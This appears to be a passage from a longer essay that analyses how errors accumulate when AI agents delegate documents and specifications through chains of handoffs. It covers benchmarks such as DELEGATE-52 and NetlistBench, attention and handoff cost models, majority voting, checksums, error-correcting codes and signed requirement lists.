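*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such losses over long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including ledgers, recipes, crystal structures and sheet music. To avoid writing a correct answer for every edit, the researchers paired each instruction with a second one that undoes it. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original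 ledger.

Each kind of document has its own program that compares the result with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. Each instruction goes to a new session that includes the current documents but none of the earlier conversation.

After ten such round trips, or 20 interactions, the 19 models had lost half the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. Python code was the main exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

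These tasks require a model to reorganise a document, so the losses should be larger than in a relay where each agent only repeats what it received. Real delegation can resemble either. Dividing a specification among subagents is much like splitting a ledger by expense, and in a separate analysis of GPT 5.2, splitting and merging were among the operations with the largest losses.

### Ten times the length, nearly six times the loss rate

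Laban and colleagues tested how document length affects GPT 5.4, using a ledger, a calendar, a playlist, a list of satellites and a spreadsheet. They started with documents of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and made shorter versions by removing entries evenly from each category. The model received the same instructions at every length. The last column of the table is calculated from the scores after 20 interactions.

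| Length in tokens | Retained after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Average loss per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 0.45% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 91.9% | 89.9% | 0.53% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 83.1% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 84.0% | 72.3% | 1.6% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 72.2% | 59.9% | 2.5% |

The share of content lost grew nearly six times as fast in the longest documents as in the shortest. If q were constant, the rows would differ only by chance. A short test could easily have missed the effect, because the pattern is hardly visible after a single round trip, when the 6,000-token documents did better than the 1,000-token ones.

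The following calculation is new and rests on only six points, from one model and five kinds of document. Suppose that the error rate per symbol grows as a power of length,

u(L) = u₀ (L/L₀)^β,

where u₀ is the error rate at a reference length L₀. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the loss rates gives β ≈ 0.8. The scores after ten interactions give about 0.9, and those after two are too erratic to use.

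With independent errors, selection can keep a message as long as L × u(L) is below ln σ. Let L_fixed be the limit ln σ / u₀ that Eigen's formula gives for a constant error rate. The new limit is then

L_max = L₀ (L_fixed/L₀)^(1/(1+β)).

The next table assumes a tenfold selective advantage and takes the fidelity of a ten-symbol message as the reference.

| Fidelity at 10 symbols | Longest message, constant fidelity | Longest message, β = 0.8 |
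|---|---|---|
| 99% | 229 | about 57 |
| 99.9% | 2,301 | about 205 |
| 99.99% | 23,025 | about 740 |

A tenfold improvement in copying now allows a message only 3.6 times as long, because longer messages are copied less accurately. The lower two rows extrapolate well beyond the tenfold range of lengths in the experiment. Without selection, the limit on length times depth similarly falls as the specification gets longer, so halving the number of hops allows a specification only about 47% longer, rather than twice as long.

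### A few large failures cause most of the loss

Both columns of limits assume that errors affect each symbol independently, but in DELEGATE-52 they came in clusters. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points. These failures caused 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and an even larger share of every other model's. The averages decline smoothly only because the failures occur at different times in different runs. After 20 interactions, 45% of GPT 5.4's runs had no critical failures, and the other 55% had lost an average of about 48 points to such failures.

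Clustering leaves more copies intact for the same average loss. Suppose 40 requirements go through 20 steps, and each step destroys an average of 2.5% of what is left. In both cases below, about 60% of the requirements survive, the same share that GPT 5.4 retained of the longest documents.

| | Each requirement fails independently | One step in ten destroys a quarter of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per step | 2.5% | 2.5% |
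| List intact after 1 step | 36% | 90% |
| List intact after 20 steps | practically never | 12% |
| Advantage needed for selection to keep it | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Large failures might also explain why longer documents lost a larger share. Suppose that every entry has the same small chance of setting off a failure that ruins a fifth of the document. A document with ten times as many entries then fails about ten times as often, while failures are rare. The average share lost grows in proportion to the document's length (β = 1), although no single entry has become harder to copy. The chance of copying the document without a failure would still follow Eigen's formula, with each entry's chance of setting off a failure as the error rate. In that case, the limits for β = 0.8 in the table above would be too strict.

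A fitted exponent of 0.8 is closer to this account than to independent errors at a constant rate, for which β is zero. But an average score can't be used to distinguish this account from a model that copies every entry a little less accurately in a long document. Counting how many documents of each length came back completely intact would help to decide between the two.

Large failures should be easier for a checker to catch than scattered small ones if they leave visible traces. In the weakest models, 70–73% of the loss was missing content, so the documents shrank. In the two Claude 4.6 models, deletion accounted for only 22–27% of the loss, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Laban and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning. For pairs of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's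 own scores. A reviewer built on the same kind of model could therefore accept a badly damaged document.

### Losses slow down over 100 interactions

The rate of loss also fell over time. In runs of 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 retained 72.9% after 20, 66.2% after 50 and 58.7% after 100. At the average rate of the first 20 interactions, it would have retained about 21% after 100.

Much of the slowdown may come from repetition. Each document had only five to ten pairs of edits, so a long run reused them. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 retained 87% after 20 interactions when it repeated a single pair of edits and 67% when it cycled through several. A document that has already been through an edit may have little left for that edit to damage. Some documents may also be more fragile than others, which would slow the average loss, as it did for the elements of the library story.

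None of the models levelled off completely, even after 50 round trips. Still, a loss rate measured over the first few steps would exaggerate the damage in a long chain that repeats the same kind of work. Losses might not slow down as much in a chain where every agent does something new.

### Objections to the benchmark

In the main experiment, the models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the task did not require. Without these, GPT 5.4 retained 77.8% after 20 interactions instead of 71.5%, so the loss depends partly on what else is in the model's context. The size experiment left these documents out, so they can't explain its results.

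The models' lack of good editing tools is a more serious objection. Laban and colleagues repeated the test with tools for reading and writing files and running code, and GPT 5.4 did slightly worse, at 68.3%. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News thread about the paper, the commenter simonw replied that reading a file and writing it out again is the same risky procedure with an extra step. The tools lacked commands he considered essential, which replace or insert a passage without rewriting the rest. He concluded that the results depend more on the design of the tools than on the models.

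The record of tool use partly supports him. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and wrote files out directly for most of the others. Better tools would not remove every error, because Laban and colleagues chose tasks that a short program could not do alone. But better tools could protect the parts of a document that an edit doesn't touch.

Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that commercial systems can reduce such losses with verification and specialised tools, and that the benchmark does not measure whether users get their work done.

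The figures also apply to models that existed in April 2026. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, a model released 16 months later. Newer models may well lose less at every length, but a better average score would not show whether the gap between short and long documents has also narrowed.

### Fifteen edits in one instruction

An agent following a specification must satisfy many requirements at once, so the specification's length could also affect how well the agent carries it out. *NetlistBench* (2026) tests this on netlists, text files that list the components of an electronic circuit and their connections. Each instruction contains 3 to 15 interdependent edits. A Claude model got everything right in 80% of cases with three edits and 26% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 71% to 34%.

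Most of this decline in fidelity with length comes from having more edits to get right. Claude completed all three edits 80% of the time, which corresponds to 92.8% accuracy per edit if edits succeed independently. At that rate, it would complete all fifteen edits 33% of the time. It did so 26% of the time, which corresponds to 91.4% per edit, so its accuracy per edit hardly changed. GPT-4.1's accuracy per edit rose from 89% to 93%.

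The edits were not independent, so these percentages only summarise the results. They still show why a falling rate of complete success is weak evidence against a constant q. That rate would fall even if q were constant, as Eigen assumed, but the average share retained would not.

### More items compete for attention

He measured whether an agent uses an item at all, based on 600 recorded runs of a research agent that searches the web and then opens some of the sources it has found. In the model fitted to these runs, an item among b competing items gets through with probability

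r(b) = C b^(−δ).

The estimate of δ is 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.38. Doubling the number of sources therefore reduces the agent's chance of ever opening a particular one by about 21%. The estimate uses 98,768 sources and compares only sources that the agent had a similar number of further chances to open. A second estimate, based on whether a source appeared in the final answer, was 0.40.

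It is less clear that the agent forgot the sources it never opened. An agent with 300 sources needs each one less than an agent with ten does, whereas a specification may need all 300 of its requirements. In the preprint, agents with 200 to 400 sources chose one of the ten newest in 22% of cases, compared with 3.8% expected by chance. They may have been losing access to older sources, but the newest results also answer the agent's latest query. All 600 runs used the same agent design.

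The effect was much weaker within a single batch of search results. The agent mentioned about a third of the results in its next message whether the search had returned 5 or 41, and the fitted exponent was only 0.13. If specifications behave the same way, a requirement is more likely to be lost because of everything the agent reads afterwards than because of the length of its own list.

He's estimate that one brief in sixteen goes off-target concerns a different kind of loss, which does not depend on the brief's length. The estimate is based on other researchers' labels for benchmark runs. Counting only runs in which an agent drifted from its task or ignored what it was told lowers it to about one in 43. Fitting all the frameworks together, without allowing for their different baselines, raises it to one in ten. He treats one in sixteen as an upper limit on the harm, partly because a subagent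 with a misdirected brief often still returns something useful.

### When splitting the work pays

He's formula implies that giving each agent a smaller part to shorten its context does not reduce losses when findings have to travel back up to one agent. Suppose 100 findings go straight to the top agent. Each gets through with probability C × 100^(−δ). If ten agents each summarise ten findings and pass their summaries up, every finding has to get through two levels, competing with nine others at each, with probability C² × 10^(−δ) × 10^(−δ) = C² × 100^(−δ). The crowding penalty is the same, but the extra level multiplies the probability by another factor of C. He's measured value of C, from searches that returned a single result, was 0.57. With the loss from misdirected briefs included, two levels deliver about 54% as many findings as one.

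In their October preprint *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) reach a different conclusion for a task that is a chain of steps. In their model, a single agent accumulates more text with every step and becomes more likely to fail. A fresh agent starts with only the task statement and a summary, but the summary may omit something that later steps need. Splitting the task helps once it prevents more failures than the handoffs cause.

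They measure the cost of a step as g = −ln(probability that the step succeeds), so that the costs of successive steps add up. Suppose that g rises by λ for each token in the agent's context, that each step adds k tokens, and that a handoff uses a summary of s tokens and adds a cost of h. If every step goes to a new agent, splitting wins when the number of steps is greater than

2(h + λs) / (λk).

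Their example is a ledger in which the agent checks one transaction per step. With k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the formula gives 21.5, so splitting becomes worthwhile at 22 transactions.

Handing over after every transaction is still more often than is best. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five here. With 100 transactions, the formulas give a single agent almost no chance of getting all of them right, compared with about 5% for one transaction per agent and 16% for five. If accuracy did not depend on context length, λ would be zero and no number of handoffs would help.

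Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how one language model's accuracy fell with context and how much a handoff hurt performance. From these measurements, they predicted that splitting the task would start to outperform not splitting it at 10 steps. Splitting did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover remains untested.

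The two analyses differ mainly because they relate loss, measured as −ln r, to load differently. In He's formula, loss grows with the logarithm of the load, so one round among 100 items produces the same loss as two rounds among ten. In Anchan and Sen's ledger example, loss grows in proportion to the load, so 100 items in one context produce five times the loss of two rounds of ten. Their later agents also continue the task from a summary, without passing every earlier item through another round of competition.

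Loss rates in DELEGATE-52 grew roughly as length to the power 0.8, which is much closer to the proportional case. GPT 5.4 retained 91.4% of a 1,000-token document after 20 interactions and 59.9% of a 10,000-token one. If it could edit the long document as ten separate pieces and retain 91.4% of each, splitting would be worthwhile as long as dividing and reassembling the document lost less than about a third of the content. This wouldn't work for edits that require the whole document at once, such as sorting a ledger by date or finding duplicate entries.

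## Can exact copying and error-correcting codes remove the limit?

Most of the losses described so far occurred because language models rewrote the text. Computers can also copy a file with almost no errors, without rewriting it. If every agent forwarded the firm's original document along with its own brief, the last agent would read the same words as the first, however long the document was. This is a serious objection to comparing specifications with genomes.

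### Forwarding the original

A *checksum* is a short number that a program calculates from a whole file to detect copying errors. Changing even one character almost always changes the number. The recipient repeats the calculation and asks for the file again if the result differs from the sender's.

A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing the check. If one transfer in 1,000 damages the file, an undetected error occurs about once in 4.3 trillion transfers, and the file has an even chance of surviving about three trillion transfers. Longer files are damaged more often, but this mainly means that more transfers must be repeated. In Eigen's terms, q is so close to 1 that the limit on length no longer matters in practice.

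Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of goals perfectly, far into the future. Digital error correction would repair small errors, and copies in different places would protect against the loss of any one site. They also claim that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue such goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

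The arithmetic of copying supports the first claim. The second needs more support, because an institution must work out what an old text means in situations its writers never imagined. Exact copying could help with this too, since the AI system that interprets the text is also a file, and an unchanged copy would presumably interpret the text as the original did. This is simplest if the system keeps its goals separate from everything else it learns, because otherwise learning could change the goals without any copying error.

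### Three copies and a vote

A checksum detects an error but can't repair it, so the recipient needs someone who still has a good copy. With enough redundancy, the recipient can repair the error without one. Suppose three agents copy the same brief, and a program compares their copies item by item and keeps whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting an item wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is

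3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

This assumes the worst case, in which wrong copies always agree with one another. For a master sequence with a twofold advantage, the maximum length rises from 69 symbols to about 2,300. The last column of the table shows how many hops a specification of 40 requirements can pass through without selection and still have a 90% chance of arriving complete, assuming a vote after every hop.

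| Copies per hop | Error rate after the vote | Longest message, σ = 2 | Hops for 40 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 | 270 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2,000,000 | 7,700 |

Each additional pair of copies reduces errors about thirtyfold and so allows about thirty times as many hops. The number of copies needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops.

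The program has to compare the copies item by item. With three copies of a 40-item list, a vote on each item recovers the whole list 98.8% of the time. If the program instead looks for two identical lists, it finds an intact pair only 74% of the time. For 200 items, the success rates fall to 94% and 5%.

If agents only omitted requirements, a majority vote would be unnecessary. The program could keep every item that appears in any of the three copies and would lose only one item in a million. But this rule would also keep every requirement that an agent had invented or changed.

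### Correction at every hop

Three copies help much less if nobody compares them until the end. Suppose three separate chains relay the 40 requirements, again with a 1% error rate, and a program takes a vote only after the last hop. The table compares this with a vote after every hop, which uses the same number of copies.

| Hops | One chain | Three chains, one vote at the end | Three copies, a vote at every hop |
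|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 76% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 3% | 79% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 30% |

Voting at every hop removes most errors while only one copy has them. If the vote comes later, a second copy may have the same item wrong. Without earlier votes, each copy is more likely than not to have a given item wrong from the 69th hop on, so adding more chains makes the final vote less accurate. Gács (1986) states the general principle that computers built from unreliable parts lose stored information unless they actively maintain it.

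In these calculations, the vote itself never fails. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann dealt with the harder case in which every component can fail, including those that correct errors. According to Leverentz and Thomas's *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (2018), he found that enough redundancy can bring the probability of error as close to zero as one likes.

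A small model shows how unreliable voters can preserve a message. Suppose that each hop has a large number of copies of a two-valued symbol. To make each new copy, a voter takes the majority of three random copies from the previous hop, but reports the wrong value with probability ε. If a share η of the old copies is wrong, the share of new copies that are wrong is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

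When voters fail 1% of the time, the share of wrong copies settles at 1.03% at any depth, because each vote corrects nearly all the errors in the copies it receives. When the failure rate ε is above one sixth, there is no stable level below one half, and the copies lose the message. The same limit of 16.7% applied to repeated votes among groups of three in a branching tree. Voting keeps errors from building up here, as selection does in Eigen's tank, and it has its own threshold.

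For exact copies of a file, ordinary code can do the voting, and it practically never fails. But if a language model has to judge whether two differently worded requirements mean the same thing, the voter itself is unreliable, which is the problem von Neumann faced.

### Errors that all copies share

Voting removes errors only if the copies fail independently. Suppose that one-tenth of the errors affect all copies together, perhaps because the sentence is ambiguous and every agent misreads it the same way. The error rate of a single copy is still 1%, but voting cannot correct 0.1 percentage points of it. With a twofold advantage, three copies raise the maximum length to about 560 symbols instead of 2,300, and no number of copies can raise it above 693.

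Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, as an agent and its checker can. Different models would probably have fewer mistakes in common, but they could still misread the same ambiguous sentence.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves.

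The system assigned each move to new agents running gpt-4.1-mini. Each agent received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and had to return the next move and the new positions. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.

If an answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree, the right answer wins the vote with probability

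1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. At one error per 1,000 answers, a lone agent would almost certainly make a mistake within 10,000 moves. A lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of completing all million moves correctly, and a lead of four would do the same for a billion. As with the copies of a brief, the redundancy needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

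The system solved the puzzle without error, although the model's errors on individual steps were not quite independent. Meyerson and colleagues had earlier run the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times, which suggested that errors were nearly independent. In the full run, however, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, and without filtering, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted. An earlier version of their software had tried to repair the formatting instead, which let more of them through.

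The puzzle is a favourable case because each step has exactly one right answer once the strategy is fixed, so a program can compare votes exactly and researchers can measure the error rate in advance. The next agent can also learn everything it needs to know about the earlier moves from the positions of the disks. The experiment combined voting with verbatim forwarding, because software inserted the same strategy into every prompt and no agent had to pass it on in its own words.

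The researchers also decided what counted as a step. Meyerson and Qiu call this kind of assumption an *oracle decomposition*, a way of dividing a problem that researchers assume is available without considering how to find it. In real delegation, an agent has to find the division itself. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from agents that proposed and voted on ways to divide large multiplications, but multiplication also has exact answers.

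Their analysis shows that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent handles at once, because long answers rarely match exactly. A brief for billing software is a long answer with no single correct wording. Three careful agents might write three different good briefs, and a program looking for identical text would find no majority.

### A paraphrase has no list of valid messages

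Error-correcting codes depend on an agreement about which messages are valid. The Hamming code, for example, adds three check digits to every four binary digits. Of the 128 possible strings of seven digits, only 16 are valid, and any two of these differ in at least three places. A string with one wrong digit is therefore closer to the string that was sent than to any other valid one, so the recipient can correct it. At an error rate of 1% per digit, the recipient gets the four digits wrong about 0.2% of the time, compared with 3.9% without the code.

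Unlike a codeword in an error-correcting code, an English sentence can still be valid after a small change. If "round the tax on each line" becomes "round the tax on the total" or "calculate tax correctly", nothing in the new sentence shows that it was changed.

A code can protect the exact characters of any of these sentences only after someone has written the sentence. If the first agent replaces the rounding rule with "calculate tax correctly" and adds a checksum, the checksum will match at every later hop even though the rounding rule is missing.

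Designers can create a fixed set of valid messages by turning the specification into a form. The field for tax rounding might allow only "by line" or "on the total", and a program could reject a form that left it blank. Votes on the field would also be easy to compare. But a person or model still has to translate the firm's document into the form, and a code can't show whether the chosen value is what the firm wanted.

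### Signed requirement lists

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured translation errors and transmission errors separately. Each of their 48 invented business requests contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences, a withdrawn draft rule and background sentences. One agent read the request and wrote a handoff. Two other agents each proposed some of the settings, and a fourth combined their proposals into a final decision.

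In the simpler versions, the handoff was free text or a structured list. In the others, the first agent had to quote each requirement word for word and add a condition that a program could test. The program then checked the final decision against every condition, allowed one repair, and took no action if the decision still failed.

Some of these lists also had a *digital signature*. Like a checksum, a signature stops matching when the text changes. Calculating a valid signature requires a secret key, so it also protects against deliberate changes. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A violation is a final decision that broke a mandatory requirement. Nearly all the remaining runs ended without a decision.

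| Handoff | Violations, no interference | Correct decisions, no interference | Violations, requirement changed in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Structured list | 56.2% | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| Quoted list with program check | 14.6% | 47.9% | 79.2% |
| The same, signed | 14.6% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Signed, with a correct list supplied | 0% | 60.4% | 0% |

Signing the list stopped every violation caused by a change in transit, as expected, because the system rejected any altered list. Without a signature, the program checked the decision against the altered requirement and usually approved it. But the signed system could not recover the original list, so it made no correct decisions in these runs either. It could have continued if it had been built to request the list again, as systems do after a failed checksum.

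Without interference, signing made no difference to the violation rate. The program check cut the rate from 56.2% to 14.6%, mostly by blocking bad decisions, while the rate of correct decisions hardly changed.

The remaining 14.6% came from the first agent's reading of the request. When Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list, the violations disappeared. The agent had captured only 85% of the mandatory requirements correctly, and 54 of the 139 items on its lists were preferences that it had quoted exactly but wrongly marked as mandatory. If an agent captured each of 40 requirements with the same 85% reliability, and errors were independent, the list would be complete about 0.2% of the time, and otherwise exact copying would preserve an incomplete list.

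Without interference, two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, violated a requirement less often with an ordinary structured list (2.8% and 8.3% of runs) than with a signed one (11.1% and 16.7%). Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. For gpt-oss-20b, they found that the program was enforcing requirements the first agent had extracted incorrectly. Signing still stopped all violations caused by changes in transit, but it gave no protection when misleading text had entered the request before extraction. Every violation in those signed runs came from a list that was already wrong when the system signed it.

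A check before signing can catch some of these errors. In a later analysis of the recorded runs, Chen and colleagues applied a program that refused to sign any list with certain faults, such as failing to cover a sentence in the request that contained a word like "must". Without interference, the program removed all violations for two of the models and reduced them from 11.1% to 2.8% for gpt-oss-20b. But it also refused between 11% and 46% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. Some of those refusals prevented a violation, while others blocked a correct decision. The test also favoured the program, because its rules came from the same sentence patterns as the requests, and real customers express obligations in many more ways.

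### What exact copying does to the budget

Even if agents sometimes misread a specification, forwarding the original stops their misreadings from accumulating. Suppose that an agent reads each of 40 requirements correctly 99% of the time. If each agent works from the previous agent's version, the last agent in a chain of five hops has all 40 right only 13% of the time. If every agent reads the firm's own document, the figure is 67%, whether there are five hops or a hundred. The budget for length times depth becomes a budget for length alone:

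L ≤ ln(1/P) / (−ln r),

where r is the probability of reading one requirement correctly and P is the required chance of getting them all right. With r at 99%, an even chance allows 69 requirements at any depth.

Delegation also creates instructions that have no original to copy. The agent that divides the billing software has to tell each subagent which part to build and how it connects to the others, and the firm's document doesn't cover this. Suppose each of five hops adds two such details, each detail is right 99% of the time, and software forwards them unchanged. The chance that the last agent has everything right then falls from 67% to about 60%, and it keeps falling with every further hop.

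The rate may be worse in practice. If one brief in sixteen goes off target, as He estimates, five successive briefs would all stay on target about 73% of the time. Some of the failures behind that estimate were agents ignoring a message, which exact copying can't prevent. Giving every agent the firm's document might prevent other failures, because agents could notice when a brief departs from it.

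Long attachments can themselves cause losses, since GPT 5.4 preserved less of a document when its context also contained irrelevant material. A system could instead give each subagent a short brief, the exact wording of the requirements that apply to it, and access to the full document. The delegating agent would choose requirements by number, and software would insert the text. A program could then confirm that every number appears in at least one brief, but not that each requirement went to the right subagent, such as the rounding rule to the one that calculates the tax.
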